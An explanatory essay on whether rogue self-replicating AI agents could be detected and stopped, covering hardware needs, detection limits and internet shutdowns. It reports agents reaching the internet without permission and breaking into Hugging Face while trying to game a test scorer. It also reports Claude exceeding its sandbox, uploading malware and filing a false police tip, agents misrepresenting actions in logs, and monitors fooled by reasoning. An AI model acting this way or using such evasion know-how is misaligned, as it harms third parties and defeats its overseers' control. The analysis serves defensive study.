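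Even if the leading AI developers all blocked the agent, it would still have plenty of hardware on which to run an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half.

An agent that switched to an open-weight model would escape its provider's monitoring, but it could not take its old model along. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about four times as often as the larger Qwen model, excluding refusals, so an agent that switched from Opus to Qwen would become much worse at spreading. It would also have to copy a file of more than 100 gigabytes to each new machine and find a GPU to run it.

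The provider therefore has its best chance to cut off the agent before the agent installs a model of its own. If the provider waits for more evidence, the agent might by then have a few weaker copies running elsewhere, which could keep trying to get back in under new accounts.

### An agent that needs data-centre hardware

An agent running a large open-weight model would not need a model provider, but it would need data-centre GPUs, which it could rent or get by breaking into a server. The rental company or the server's owner could stop the agent without understanding it, as long as the company noticed something wrong with its customer or the owner noticed that somebody else was using the GPUs.

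The larger Qwen model Palisade used ran on two H100s, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Running one copy for a year would cost $44,000 to $70,000, and running a thousand would cost at least $44 million. An agent could steal the hardware instead, but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that few servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs.

Renting also involves identity checks. A cloud company may ask a new customer for a payment card, a phone number or an identity document. The *International AI Safety Report* found that agents couldn't reliably pass such checks in early 2026.

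These checks would be a serious obstacle to an agent working alone. They would hinder an agent much less if it had a human sponsor who could pass them on its behalf, or if it broke into servers whose owners had already passed them. They also work only if every provider applies them properly, since the agent needs just one provider that doesn't. Besides the nine largest cloud companies, Haranas lists a dozen with about 1% of the market each, and there are many smaller ones.

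The United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to prevent customers from getting round export restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries.

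To comply, data-centre operators will presumably have to find out who owns their larger customers. That might expose an agent posing as a big company, but the rule doesn't require them to check whether a customer is a person or a machine. An agent that pretended to be a small business in Ohio and rented two GPUs would probably escape notice because of its supposed location and because two GPUs are so few.

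Another part of the rule might help more with the hidden clusters METR imagined in 2024. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Many American companies are exempt, but their suppliers must still report the shipments. Better records of where chips went would give investigators somewhere to start looking, though they would still have to find out what the chips were running.

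If cloud companies and server owners shut such an agent out, it could switch to running a smaller model on ordinary devices. It would be slower, since a home computer does far fewer calculations per second than a data-centre GPU, and it would probably lose much of its ability to plan and to break into well-defended machines.

### An agent small enough for ordinary devices

To run a model, hardware must first have enough memory to hold its parameters. Developers usually store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 26 billion parameters takes up 52 gigabytes. Rounding each parameter to fit into half a byte cuts this to 13 gigabytes but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

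| Parameters | Size at two bytes each | Size at half a byte each | 80-gigabyte GPUs needed to hold the smaller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | Part of one |
| 26 billion | 52 GB | 13 GB | Part of one |
| 122 billion | 244 GB | 61 GB | 1 |
| 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 372 GB | 5 |
| 5 trillion | 10,000 GB | 2,500 GB | 32 |

A running agent also needs working memory for its growing text. If each token takes up a tenth of a megabyte (an illustrative figure), 100,000 tokens need another 10 gigabytes. The compressed 26-billion-parameter model would then need about 23 gigabytes in total. That fits on an expensive gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes, but not on most home computers. The weights alone take up more than three times the memory of a television box with 4 gigabytes, so Anthropic's researchers had to split the model across several boxes.

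*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* concludes that Qwen3.6-27B "runs on consumer-grade hardware" because it has fewer than 40 billion parameters, the limit Epoch AI uses for current gaming cards. That limit is reasonable, since 40 billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. However, Palisade tested the model on data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 54 gigabytes, too much for a gaming card, and Palisade didn't measure whether a compressed copy on such a card could still break into a machine and replicate. It might, because Palisade's larger model could still copy itself after apparently being compressed. Its weights took up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter.

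No single provider could stop an agent that ran on ordinary devices. Owners could stop it on their own devices if they noticed a slow computer or a fan that never stopped, and internet providers could cut off infected customers. An automatic update from the maker of a widely used device or operating system would come closest to a chokepoint. But the maker would first have to learn to recognise the agent, and the update wouldn't reach neglected devices like those that kept the VPNFilter malware going for years.

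Such an agent would have no other kind of machine to move to, but it might not need one. Gaming computers far outnumber suitable data-centre servers, and television boxes far outnumber gaming computers. Gaming computers are probably the more immediate danger, because a single one can hold a useful model. But their owners are more likely than television box owners to notice signs of the agent, such as half the graphics card's memory being in use.

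For now, an agent this small would be slow and not very capable, but small models are improving quickly. Palisade tested a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and its successor of the same size. The older model gained full control of the target in 9 of 25 runs and the newer one in 25 of 31, an improvement too large to be luck.

Qwen3.6-27B needed one GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, about a quarter of the cost of the larger Qwen model's hardware, and it succeeded more often. The two models used different harnesses, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that an agent gains little at this task by running the larger model. Adapting to defenders over several weeks is harder, and a larger model may still have a big advantage there.

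Defenders' models are improving too, so when a small model matches today's best large ones, companies with good security will be using something better to find intruders and repair flaws. But a television box that hasn't been updated since it left the factory is as easy to break into in 2027 as it was in 2024, so an agent needs only a fixed level of ability to take it over, and small models are approaching that level. The need for data-centre hardware is an obstacle today, but it is likely to weaken sooner than the others, and defenders shouldn't count on it for more than a few years.

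### Weights that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model can remove the file from its website or change the licence, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working, because they run without contacting the developer. With a hosted model, the provider can withdraw a dangerous version for everyone on the day it discovers the problem.

Websites that distribute weights still have some influence. In most of Palisade's successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from the machine it was already on. In a smaller number, it worked out that the same model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face instead, though nobody had suggested this. Hugging Face could have stopped those downloads by removing the file, but not the direct copies, so an agent that lost access to the website would probably copy the weights directly.

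The November rule doesn't change this, because licensing chips can't retrieve weights already on people's disks. A government that wanted to keep a particular model away from rogue agents would have to act before the model was released. Afterwards, it could restrict only the hardware needed to run the model, and smaller models need less hardware.

The best model an agent can count on is therefore the best released one that its hardware can run. New releases can raise that level of capability, but nothing can lower it as long as somebody keeps the files. Defenders can only make that capability matter less, by fixing the flaws such a model can find.

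## Whether the copies could be found

Fixing flaws protects machines that an agent hasn't reached yet, but defenders need to identify the machines it has reached before they can clear them.

### What a copy leaves for defenders to see

A full copy of an agent is hard to install without leaving evidence. Its weights have to arrive over the network, and even the 27-billion-parameter model in Palisade's tests takes up 54 gigabytes. Once the copy is running, it fills the GPU's memory, keeps the processor busy and uses more electricity. If it looks for other machines to infect, it contacts many unfamiliar addresses in a short time. A thin copy needs no large download, but it has to keep calling a model somewhere else.

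Any of this would look odd on the server of a small accounting firm, though perhaps nobody there is looking. Most of it is routine in a data centre that does AI work. Engineers download weights of the same size every day, training runs keep GPUs busy for weeks, and legitimate coding agents run through the night. Companies also scan their own networks for flaws, increasingly with AI. A copy would therefore stand out least in the places that have most of the suitable hardware.

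Even a good alarm would produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 GPU servers, ten of which host a rogue copy, and its alarm catches 99% of copies but also goes off on 1% of the other servers. Staff would get about 1,000 false alerts and ten real ones. If they added a second, equally good alarm and investigated only the servers that set off both, the false alerts would fall to about ten, provided the two alarms' errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a large legitimate AI job can set off one alarm with a big download and the other with a busy processor.

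### How long intruders usually go unnoticed

Security firms call the time between a break-in and its discovery the dwell time. *M-Trends 2026* (Mandiant, 2026), an annual report from a security firm owned by Google, gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant (2026) links the rise to intruders who stay hidden for long periods, often on routers and other devices at the edge of a network that lack the usual monitoring. If the number of copies of an agent doubled every three days, one copy would become about 25 in 14 days.

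But the median describes human intruders, and an agent might be much easier or harder to notice. Some of the criminals in Mandiant's cases wanted to do damage immediately, which tends to give them away, while spies wanted to stay as long as possible. The median depends on the mix of the two, and a self-replicating agent may not behave like either.

The figure also covers only break-ins that somebody eventually discovered and thought worth a professional investigation. Households don't hire firms like Mandiant to examine their television boxes, so the typical dwell time on household devices could be far longer. But a spreading agent could be noticed sooner than a spy, because it has to keep breaking into new machines while a spy can stay quietly on one. Two weeks is best treated as a rough guide to how long a competent human intruder goes undetected at an organisation that can afford investigators.

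### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents acting on a large scale before anyone stopped them. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI's technical report says that 198 of those tasks have never been solved by any model, and that agents stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat.

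According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the roughly 1,200 agents that made contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. The roughly 700 that joined the attack seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI reports that the attacking agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator access across several groups of them. But there had been signs of trouble for weeks.

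| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team | Saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders | Received an alert about scanning inside the research network, traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's responders | Found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software server, and replaced it |
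| 8 July | Nobody at OpenAI | Agents reached the internet through the replacement server |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | Detected the intrusion and cut off the agents' access |
| 16 July | The public | Learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, which didn't know who was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI's responders | Received an alert about unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
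| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same attack |
| 29 July | OpenAI | Found and shut down another version of the research model, six days after reporting that all of them were off |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June is the clearest example. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders even discovered that the agents were using a message board, but they let the test continue, presumably because scanning is expected during a hacking test. On 5 July they dealt with the damaged server, but the incident response leaders did not realise that the agents' communication mattered, and testing resumed two days later.

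Several layers of Hugging Face's security system also picked up signs of the attack, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology company noze. But nobody gave the alerts a high enough priority, so staff didn't see how they were connected while the attack was going on.

Hugging Face noticed the agents within about three days of the first intrusion on 11 July, far sooner than Mandiant's median, but they still had time to download four private code repositories. The exact day of detection is unclear. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. The agents' last action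 was on Monday 13 July, which would put the detection on Saturday 11 July, in the previous week.

OpenAI, which was running the agents, took longer. Eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the alert that led it to stop the tests. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to fool human reviewers, although they did try to deceive the automatic scorer, so the delay was not due to their skill at hiding from people. An agent that tried to hide from its developer might have kept running for longer.

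However, OpenAI wasn't watching these agents very closely. It had mainly monitored the agents its staff used for coding, and paid less attention to research tests like this one. It says that its current system, in which AI monitors read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

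### How much work the investigation took

Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The safety filters on the hosted models it tried first blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator studying an attack from somebody planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that later completed Anthropic's copying test, and ran it on its own computers. It now advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

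METR's investigation was larger still. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They still missed a small fraction of the activity.

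The records weren't completely reliable either. METR found that agents managed to misrepresent some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. Both may be true if they refer to different records, but the disagreement matters because investigators need at least one set of logs that an agent can't change.

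Commenters on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, complained that the inquiry covered only about a week of activity and relied heavily on GPT-5.6, a model that had taken part in the attack. One also objected that OpenAI could redact what METR published. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the report. These are fair reasons to be cautious about conclusions on why the agents behaved as they did. The basic timeline is better supported, because Hugging Face investigated separately and its account fits OpenAI's.

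The investigators also had the advantage that OpenAI had kept the transcripts of its own agents in one place. In an outbreak, if 1,200 copies were running on machines with 1,200 owners, investigators would have to ask each owner for whatever logs existed, and many household devices keep hardly any.

### What Anthropic found in its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations in total. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left the connection open through a configuration mistake.

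Anthropic began the review on 23 July and found all three intrusions by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. So the evidence was easy to find once somebody looked. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Claude had used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and in one run it had conspicuously scanned about 9,000 targets.

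An automatic defence did detect one of the intrusions. Claude had uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and PyPI's security system removed it after about an hour. That is very fast by the standards of human investigators, but 15 computers had already installed the program, and Claude then used credentials from one of them to break into a security company's systems.

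The review also missed a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, so the first pass flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for each of those runs. Anthropic had deliberately made that pass very broad, but the ratio still shows how common innocent signs of internet use are in an AI company's records.

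Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that block dangerous actions as they happen did so reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI case, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. Monitoring an agent's reasoning is therefore less reliable when the agent has misjudged its situation, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

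In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reported more cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

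In one of these cases, in July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did little harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A single web form is much harder to notice than a scan of 9,000 machines, so it isn't surprising that finding it took a long time. But the delay suggests that developers can overlook what their agents do outside the company, even when they have a full record of it.

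### Agents on their developers' computers

These cases are much stronger evidence about noticing rogue software than about stopping it, because in all of them the model was running on computers that its developer controlled. On 19 July, OpenAI knew which test its 1,200 agents belonged to and stopped them by ending that test, so it didn't have to trace them around the world. Anthropic's intrusions had stopped when the runs finished, after 10 to 34 hours of work, long before anybody discovered them.

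According to noze, the agents had set up self-restarting programs on 11 of Hugging Face's machines. These programs contained no model and depended on agents elsewhere for instructions. Hugging Face removed them by rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials. This was practical because it owned all the machines and could rebuild them without anyone else's permission.

Material that agents left behind also caused trouble at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found secret keys that the earlier agents had left in a shared storage area, and used them to regain administrator access. No copy of the earlier agents had survived there. Defenders who search only for running copies might therefore miss leftover material, such as keys, that makes the next break-in easy.

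OpenAI needed six more days to find the version of the research model that turned up on 29 July, even though it was on the company's own computers and the company was trying hard to shut down every version. It was a saved version that few people were using, and it was neither rogue nor hidden. A search through computers belonging to strangers would probably take much longer.

### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

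METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published before the July attack became known, studied more directly whether agents could resist removal. It examined groups of agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission, which it calls rogue deployments, and considered only those inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and to private information about how they monitored their agents.

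METR assessed what harm the agents could do (means), whether they might attempt it (motive), and whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards (opportunity). It concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, running without permission, but could not have made them "highly robust". The deployments probably wouldn't have survived a serious effort to find and remove them.

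The clean-up at OpenAI fits this judgement. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders shut down six programs that agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled the 311 storage areas that served as message boards. But those agents were trying to pass a test and made no great effort to survive, so the episode shows only that responders can remove agents with administrator access when the agents don't resist much.

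METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026. The first assessment is now about nine months old, and it covered older models than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Relying on it for December's models would be unwise.

METR acknowledges limits on its independence. The companies couldn't veto the report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but they could remove their private information from it, and could withdraw silently before approving any of that information for publication. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that weren't especially relevant. It says it stands by its conclusions, but any bias from this process would tend to make the report too favorable to the companies.

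The report's reassuring half applies only inside a company. An agent hiding on its developer's computers can reach plenty of GPUs, but one organisation owns all the machines, employs a security team and can switch any of them off. Outside, the agent would have trouble finding hardware, but no single organisation could search everywhere it might be, so an agent too fragile to last a week at OpenAI might last for months on a forgotten university server.

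### Faster ways to stop an agent

Since July, developers have made it much quicker to stop agents on their own machines. OpenAI wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the agent's activity. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

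On that schedule, a dangerous agent might run for about an hour after the monitor spotted it. On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. The faster schedule would have helped that day, but a 35-second halt wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when the responders had the alert and decided to let the test continue. The 30-minute rule is more relevant to that mistake, because it makes pausing the default when people are unsure.

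OpenAI may eventually leave people out of the decision to shut down an AI system. The company told members of Congress in September that it was working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, according to Goryachev, who writes about AI governance on a personal website. Goryachev also describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July that would require powerful AI systems to have a shutdown mechanism and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use after certain incidents.

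Shutting down an agent also requires knowing whose it is. Hugging Face didn't know during the attack which model was behind it or whether that model was hosted or open-weight, so it couldn't have asked OpenAI to stop it. OpenAI could shut down its agents but didn't connect them with the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. A shared channel for victims to quickly ask every major developer to check its logs might have saved more time than a faster shutdown.

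None of these systems can stop a copy that runs the model on somebody else's computer, because a halt order only works on the developer's own machines. If someone had stolen a model's weights, its developer could stop every job in its data centres within 35 seconds and still not know how many copies were running elsewhere.

Somebody would then have to notice each copy on the machine where it was running. Hugging Face did this within about three days, using specialised staff and its own AI tools. The two organisations that Anthropic contacted in July had the evidence on their own systems, in one case possibly since April, but learned of it only because Anthropic told them.

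## Whether the networks themselves could be switched off

If an agent spread to so many machines that their owners couldn't find and clean them all, governments might consider disabling the infrastructure those machines depend on. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, complained to Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking how well they would work.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options: shutting down the internet worldwide, damaging electronics with a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, and releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue AI. Each might reach the whole world, and the United States could conceivably carry out any of them alone at short notice.

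Vermeer assumed an agent far more dangerous than any so far, one that had spread around the world or soon would, posed an imminent and catastrophic threat, and might be able to keep running without human maintainers. Against a less dangerous agent, the same measures would do just as much damage for less benefit.

### Three ways to shut down the internet

A network shutdown is meant to stop the copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considered three methods, which governments could combine.

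One way to switch off the networks would be to interfere with routing. If all the biggest backbone companies withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need control of most of those companies at the same time, and many are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems at other networks might also detect the change and automatically reverse it. Vermeer thinks a very capable agent might set up new routes through smaller networks it controlled.

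Governments could instead target the domain name system. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries, so Vermeer considers this the more tractable option. However, many other servers keep copies of the information, and most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. A more basic problem is that domain names exist because people find numerical addresses hard to remember, and an agent could simply keep a list of the numbers. This kind of shutdown might therefore do more to stop people from using the internet than to stop the agent.

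The third way is to disconnect the equipment. More than 1,500 exchange points join networks together, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer thinks that disconnecting everything quickly enough to matter would be physically impossible. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still carry some of it.

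A partial shutdown like this would hinder copying much more than coordination. At 100 megabits per second, the 54 gigabytes of weights in Palisade's smaller test take 72 minutes to transfer. At 1 megabit per second, they would take five days, but a thousand-word message would still arrive in well under a second. Copies that carry their own weights would have trouble spreading between regions, but existing copies could still plan together.

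Vermeer concludes that interfering with routing or domain names might be feasible, at least temporarily, but that a thorough physical disconnection is not. None of these methods would delete any copies of the rogue software.

### The dispute over hubs

Network theory gives some support to the idea that defenders could break up the internet by disabling a few important places. Albert, Jeong and Barabási made the best-known case for it in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). They studied scale-free networks, in which most members have few links and a few members, the hubs, have a great many. They reported that the share of members with *k* links on the internet falls roughly in proportion to *k*^−2.48, so members with ten times as many links are about 300 times rarer.

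Networks of this kind survive accidents well, because a random failure nearly always hits a member with few links. An attacker who picks out the hubs does much more damage. Albert and colleagues tested this on a map of the internet with 6,209 members, each a whole network such as a phone company's. Removing 2.5% of them at random did not change the average number of steps between the rest. Removing the best-connected 2.5%, or about 155 networks, more than tripled that average, and at about 3% the internet broke into fragments. If that is right, defenders who wanted to shut down the internet would need to target fewer than 200 networks.

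Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, replied that the real internet has no such hubs. A router, the machine that passes traffic along, can handle only so much in total, so it can have many slow connections or a few fast ones. Engineers put routers with a few fast connections in the core of the network, and those with many slow ones at the edge, where they serve homes and offices. The routers with the most connections are therefore at the edge, and losing one cuts off only the users nearby.

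Doyle and colleagues compared two model networks that had the same numbers of links per router but different arrangements. The one built around hubs could carry about 5 gigabits per second, and the one laid out like a real backbone could carry 576. The backbone-like network still outperformed the intact hub network after losing many of its most important routers.

The two sides were partly talking about different things, since a single node on the map that Albert and colleagues used may be a network with thousands of routers in dozens of cities. *A critical look at power law modelling of the Internet* (2009) argues that it is unrealistic to imagine anyone "attacking" a whole network of this kind, and adds that a link on the map doesn't guarantee that traffic can use it. That is a good objection if the attacker has bombs or malware, but a weaker one if the attacker is a government, which can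 order a company to switch off its own network. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, by some of the same researchers as the 2005 reply, accepts that it is reasonable to ask how the internet would cope with economic or regulatory disruption at this level, provided the answer takes rerouting into account.

Doyle and colleagues have the better argument on the narrower question of whether defenders could break the internet by destroying equipment, because they worked from how engineers actually build networks. Their findings are compatible with Vermeer's short list of major exchange points. One building can hold the equipment of hundreds of networks, so destroying it would remove a lot of the internet's capacity without splitting it into pieces.

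Doyle and colleagues also noted that the internet copes very well with parts that "fail off" (disappear) but badly with parts that "fail on" (stay connected and misbehave). This weakness matters more for rogue agents, which would fail on, as would worms, one of the paper's own examples. A physical shutdown removes parts of the internet to stop such an agent, but that is the kind of damage the internet handles best. Mass withdrawal of routes would instead use the internet's own rules to disrupt it, which may be why Vermeer finds that more feasible than cutting cables.

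### National shutdowns in Egypt and Iran

Nobody has tried to shut down the whole internet, but governments have often disconnected their own countries. Egypt did so during the 2011 uprising. Late on 27 January, the main internet providers withdrew their routes on the government's orders, and within an hour or so about nine-tenths of the country's networks were unreachable. One provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for a few more days. Service returned on 2 February, and the OECD put the direct cost at about $90 million.

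In November 2019, Iran reduced its connections to the outside world to about 5% of their normal level for roughly a week, while many domestic services kept working. Its shutdowns in 2026 were much longer. New Lines Magazine reports that the January shutdown lasted about seven days, while the technology site IT Brief, summarising measurements by the internet company Cloudflare, describes traffic near zero from early January until late in the month, with brief interruptions. They may define the return of service differently.

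The next shutdown began on 28 February, after the first missile strikes of a war with the United States and Israel, and lasted 88 days. According to The National (2026), it cut off more than 99% of the country. Ynet reports that the monitoring group NetBlocks considers it the longest national shutdown on record, excluding North Korea, most of which has never been connected.

Unlike Egypt, Iran seems to have filtered traffic instead of withdrawing routes. Cloudflare (2026) found that Iran's older-style internet addresses stayed in the world's routing tables although almost no traffic flowed. Filtering let the authorities make exceptions. IT Brief describes "white SIM cards" that gave selected users access to approved sites.

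Some activity continued despite the filters. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Iranian Bitcoin activity fell to about 20% of its usual level at the start of the shutdown, then climbed past 75% while overall traffic was still below 1%. The figures don't show who made the transactions, and most may have come from people with official exemptions. But they suggest that a small amount of data can support a lot of activity, and an agent's copies could coordinate with very little data.

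Iran's communications minister put the direct cost at $35.7 million a day, according to NIAC, an Iranian American advocacy group. That comes to about $3.1 billion over 88 days. RFE/RL reports that Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce gave a similar direct figure and put indirect losses at another $70 to $80 million a day. NIAC cites $70 to $80 million as the total, so it is unclear whether that range already includes the direct losses.

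A worldwide shutdown would be far more expensive. Iran's economy produces very roughly $1 billion a day, so the minister's figure is between 3% and 4% of output. The same share of the world's output would be around $11 billion a day, or more than $300 billion in a month. This estimate is probably too low, since richer economies depend more on the internet and Iran had let some users stay online. Even so, it is about equal to the "hundreds of billions" in damage that Amodei feared from a persistent botnet. A month-long shutdown would therefore make sense only against a threat considerably worse than that botnet.

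Iran's experience also suggests that a shutdown might outlast the emergency. The government kept its shutdown in place for a month and a half after the ceasefire of 8 April. When access returned on 26 May, traffic rose to as much as 90% of its earlier level, then settled at about 59%, according to IT Brief. DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) reports that communicating with the outside world was still difficult. After a shutdown aimed at a rogue agent, officials would have a better excuse to delay restoring access, because nobody could be sure that every copy of the agent was gone.

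These cases show that a determined government can disconnect nearly everyone in its territory. Many now do so readily. Cloudflare recorded a nationwide shutdown in Uganda before January's presidential election, and *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) reports that shutdowns during school exams in Sudan were the most frequent kind from April to June. But each government only had to command the companies operating in one country. A global shutdown would require nearly every government to do the same within days, and countries that refused would remain connected to each other.

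Satellite services may soon weaken even national governments' control over networks. In September, an Iranian deputy communications minister said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would no longer be able to cut off the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, called the statement an unusually direct admission that the shutdown had depended on infrastructure the state physically controlled.

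### What happens to copies that are cut off

A shutdown would stop thin copies, though a model's provider could usually stop them by closing an account. Thick copies would keep running on their own machines. Those in an office or data centre might also keep spreading through the local network, which works without the internet.

A network shutdown would also disconnect defenders. Most software updates arrive over the internet, as do new malware signatures and the alerts that customers' machines send to security companies. Many phone calls travel over the same cables. Vermeer points out that people would have to organise the agent's removal without the internet. Some defenders could prepare for this. Hugging Face investigated July's break-in with a model running on its own computers, and a company with a similar arrangement could continue investigating during a shutdown.

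In an earlier example, defenders removed a tenth of the copies each day, but the population still doubled every 5.3 days. If a shutdown cut the rates of copying and removal by 90% each, the population would still grow, but ten times more slowly.

If the defenders have prepared well enough to keep working at half speed, 1,000 copies would fall to about 94 after 88 days, the length of Iran's shutdown. But if the internet then came back and nothing else had changed, those 94 would grow to 1,000 again in about 18 days.

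A shutdown therefore helps mainly by giving defenders time, and only if they use that time to fix the flaws that let the agent spread. They would have to deliver the repairs by hand or over a few protected connections. Segerie and Gedeon's objection that an agent could lie dormant until the network returned would still apply to any machine the repairs had not reached.

### Destroying electronics with a nuclear pulse

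A nuclear weapon that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can create damaging voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. Unlike a shutdown, a pulse could in principle destroy the hardware on which an agent runs. Vermeer considered using one as a last resort and found that four things would all have to be true for it to make sense.

Nobody knows whether the pulse would do enough damage, and Vermeer thinks nobody can find out without setting one off. A metal-sided building without windows cuts the strength of the pulse's field to a tenth, and large data centres may be similarly well shielded. The power grid is more exposed because long wires pick up more energy. A pulse might therefore leave many of the agent's servers intact while cutting off electricity to everyone around them.

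The United States would also need enough weapons. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with a pause after each for the atmosphere to recover.

The attack would have to hurt the agent more than it hurt humanity. People would lose power, communications and computers, which they might need to fight whatever was left of the agent. Copies of an open-weight model on disconnected disks would probably survive, since damage depends partly on whether a device is switched on and which wires are attached to it.

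Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating. Without a convincing explanation in advance, they would see what looked like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, and concludes that the pulse may not be viable. This conclusion is cautious, because defenders who knew where the agent's hardware was could cut off its power instead, and those who didn't would have to attack whole continents.

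### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer's third option is to release software that spreads by itself and fights the rogue agent on the machines the agent has taken over. One version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would fill those machines with useless calculations, denying computing power to both the agent and the machines' owners. The other version, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find and remove the agent's copies.

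A much simpler program of this kind already exists. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread among Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. About a week later, someone released a second worm, Welchia, which got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster if it was present, and tried to download and install Microsoft's patch.

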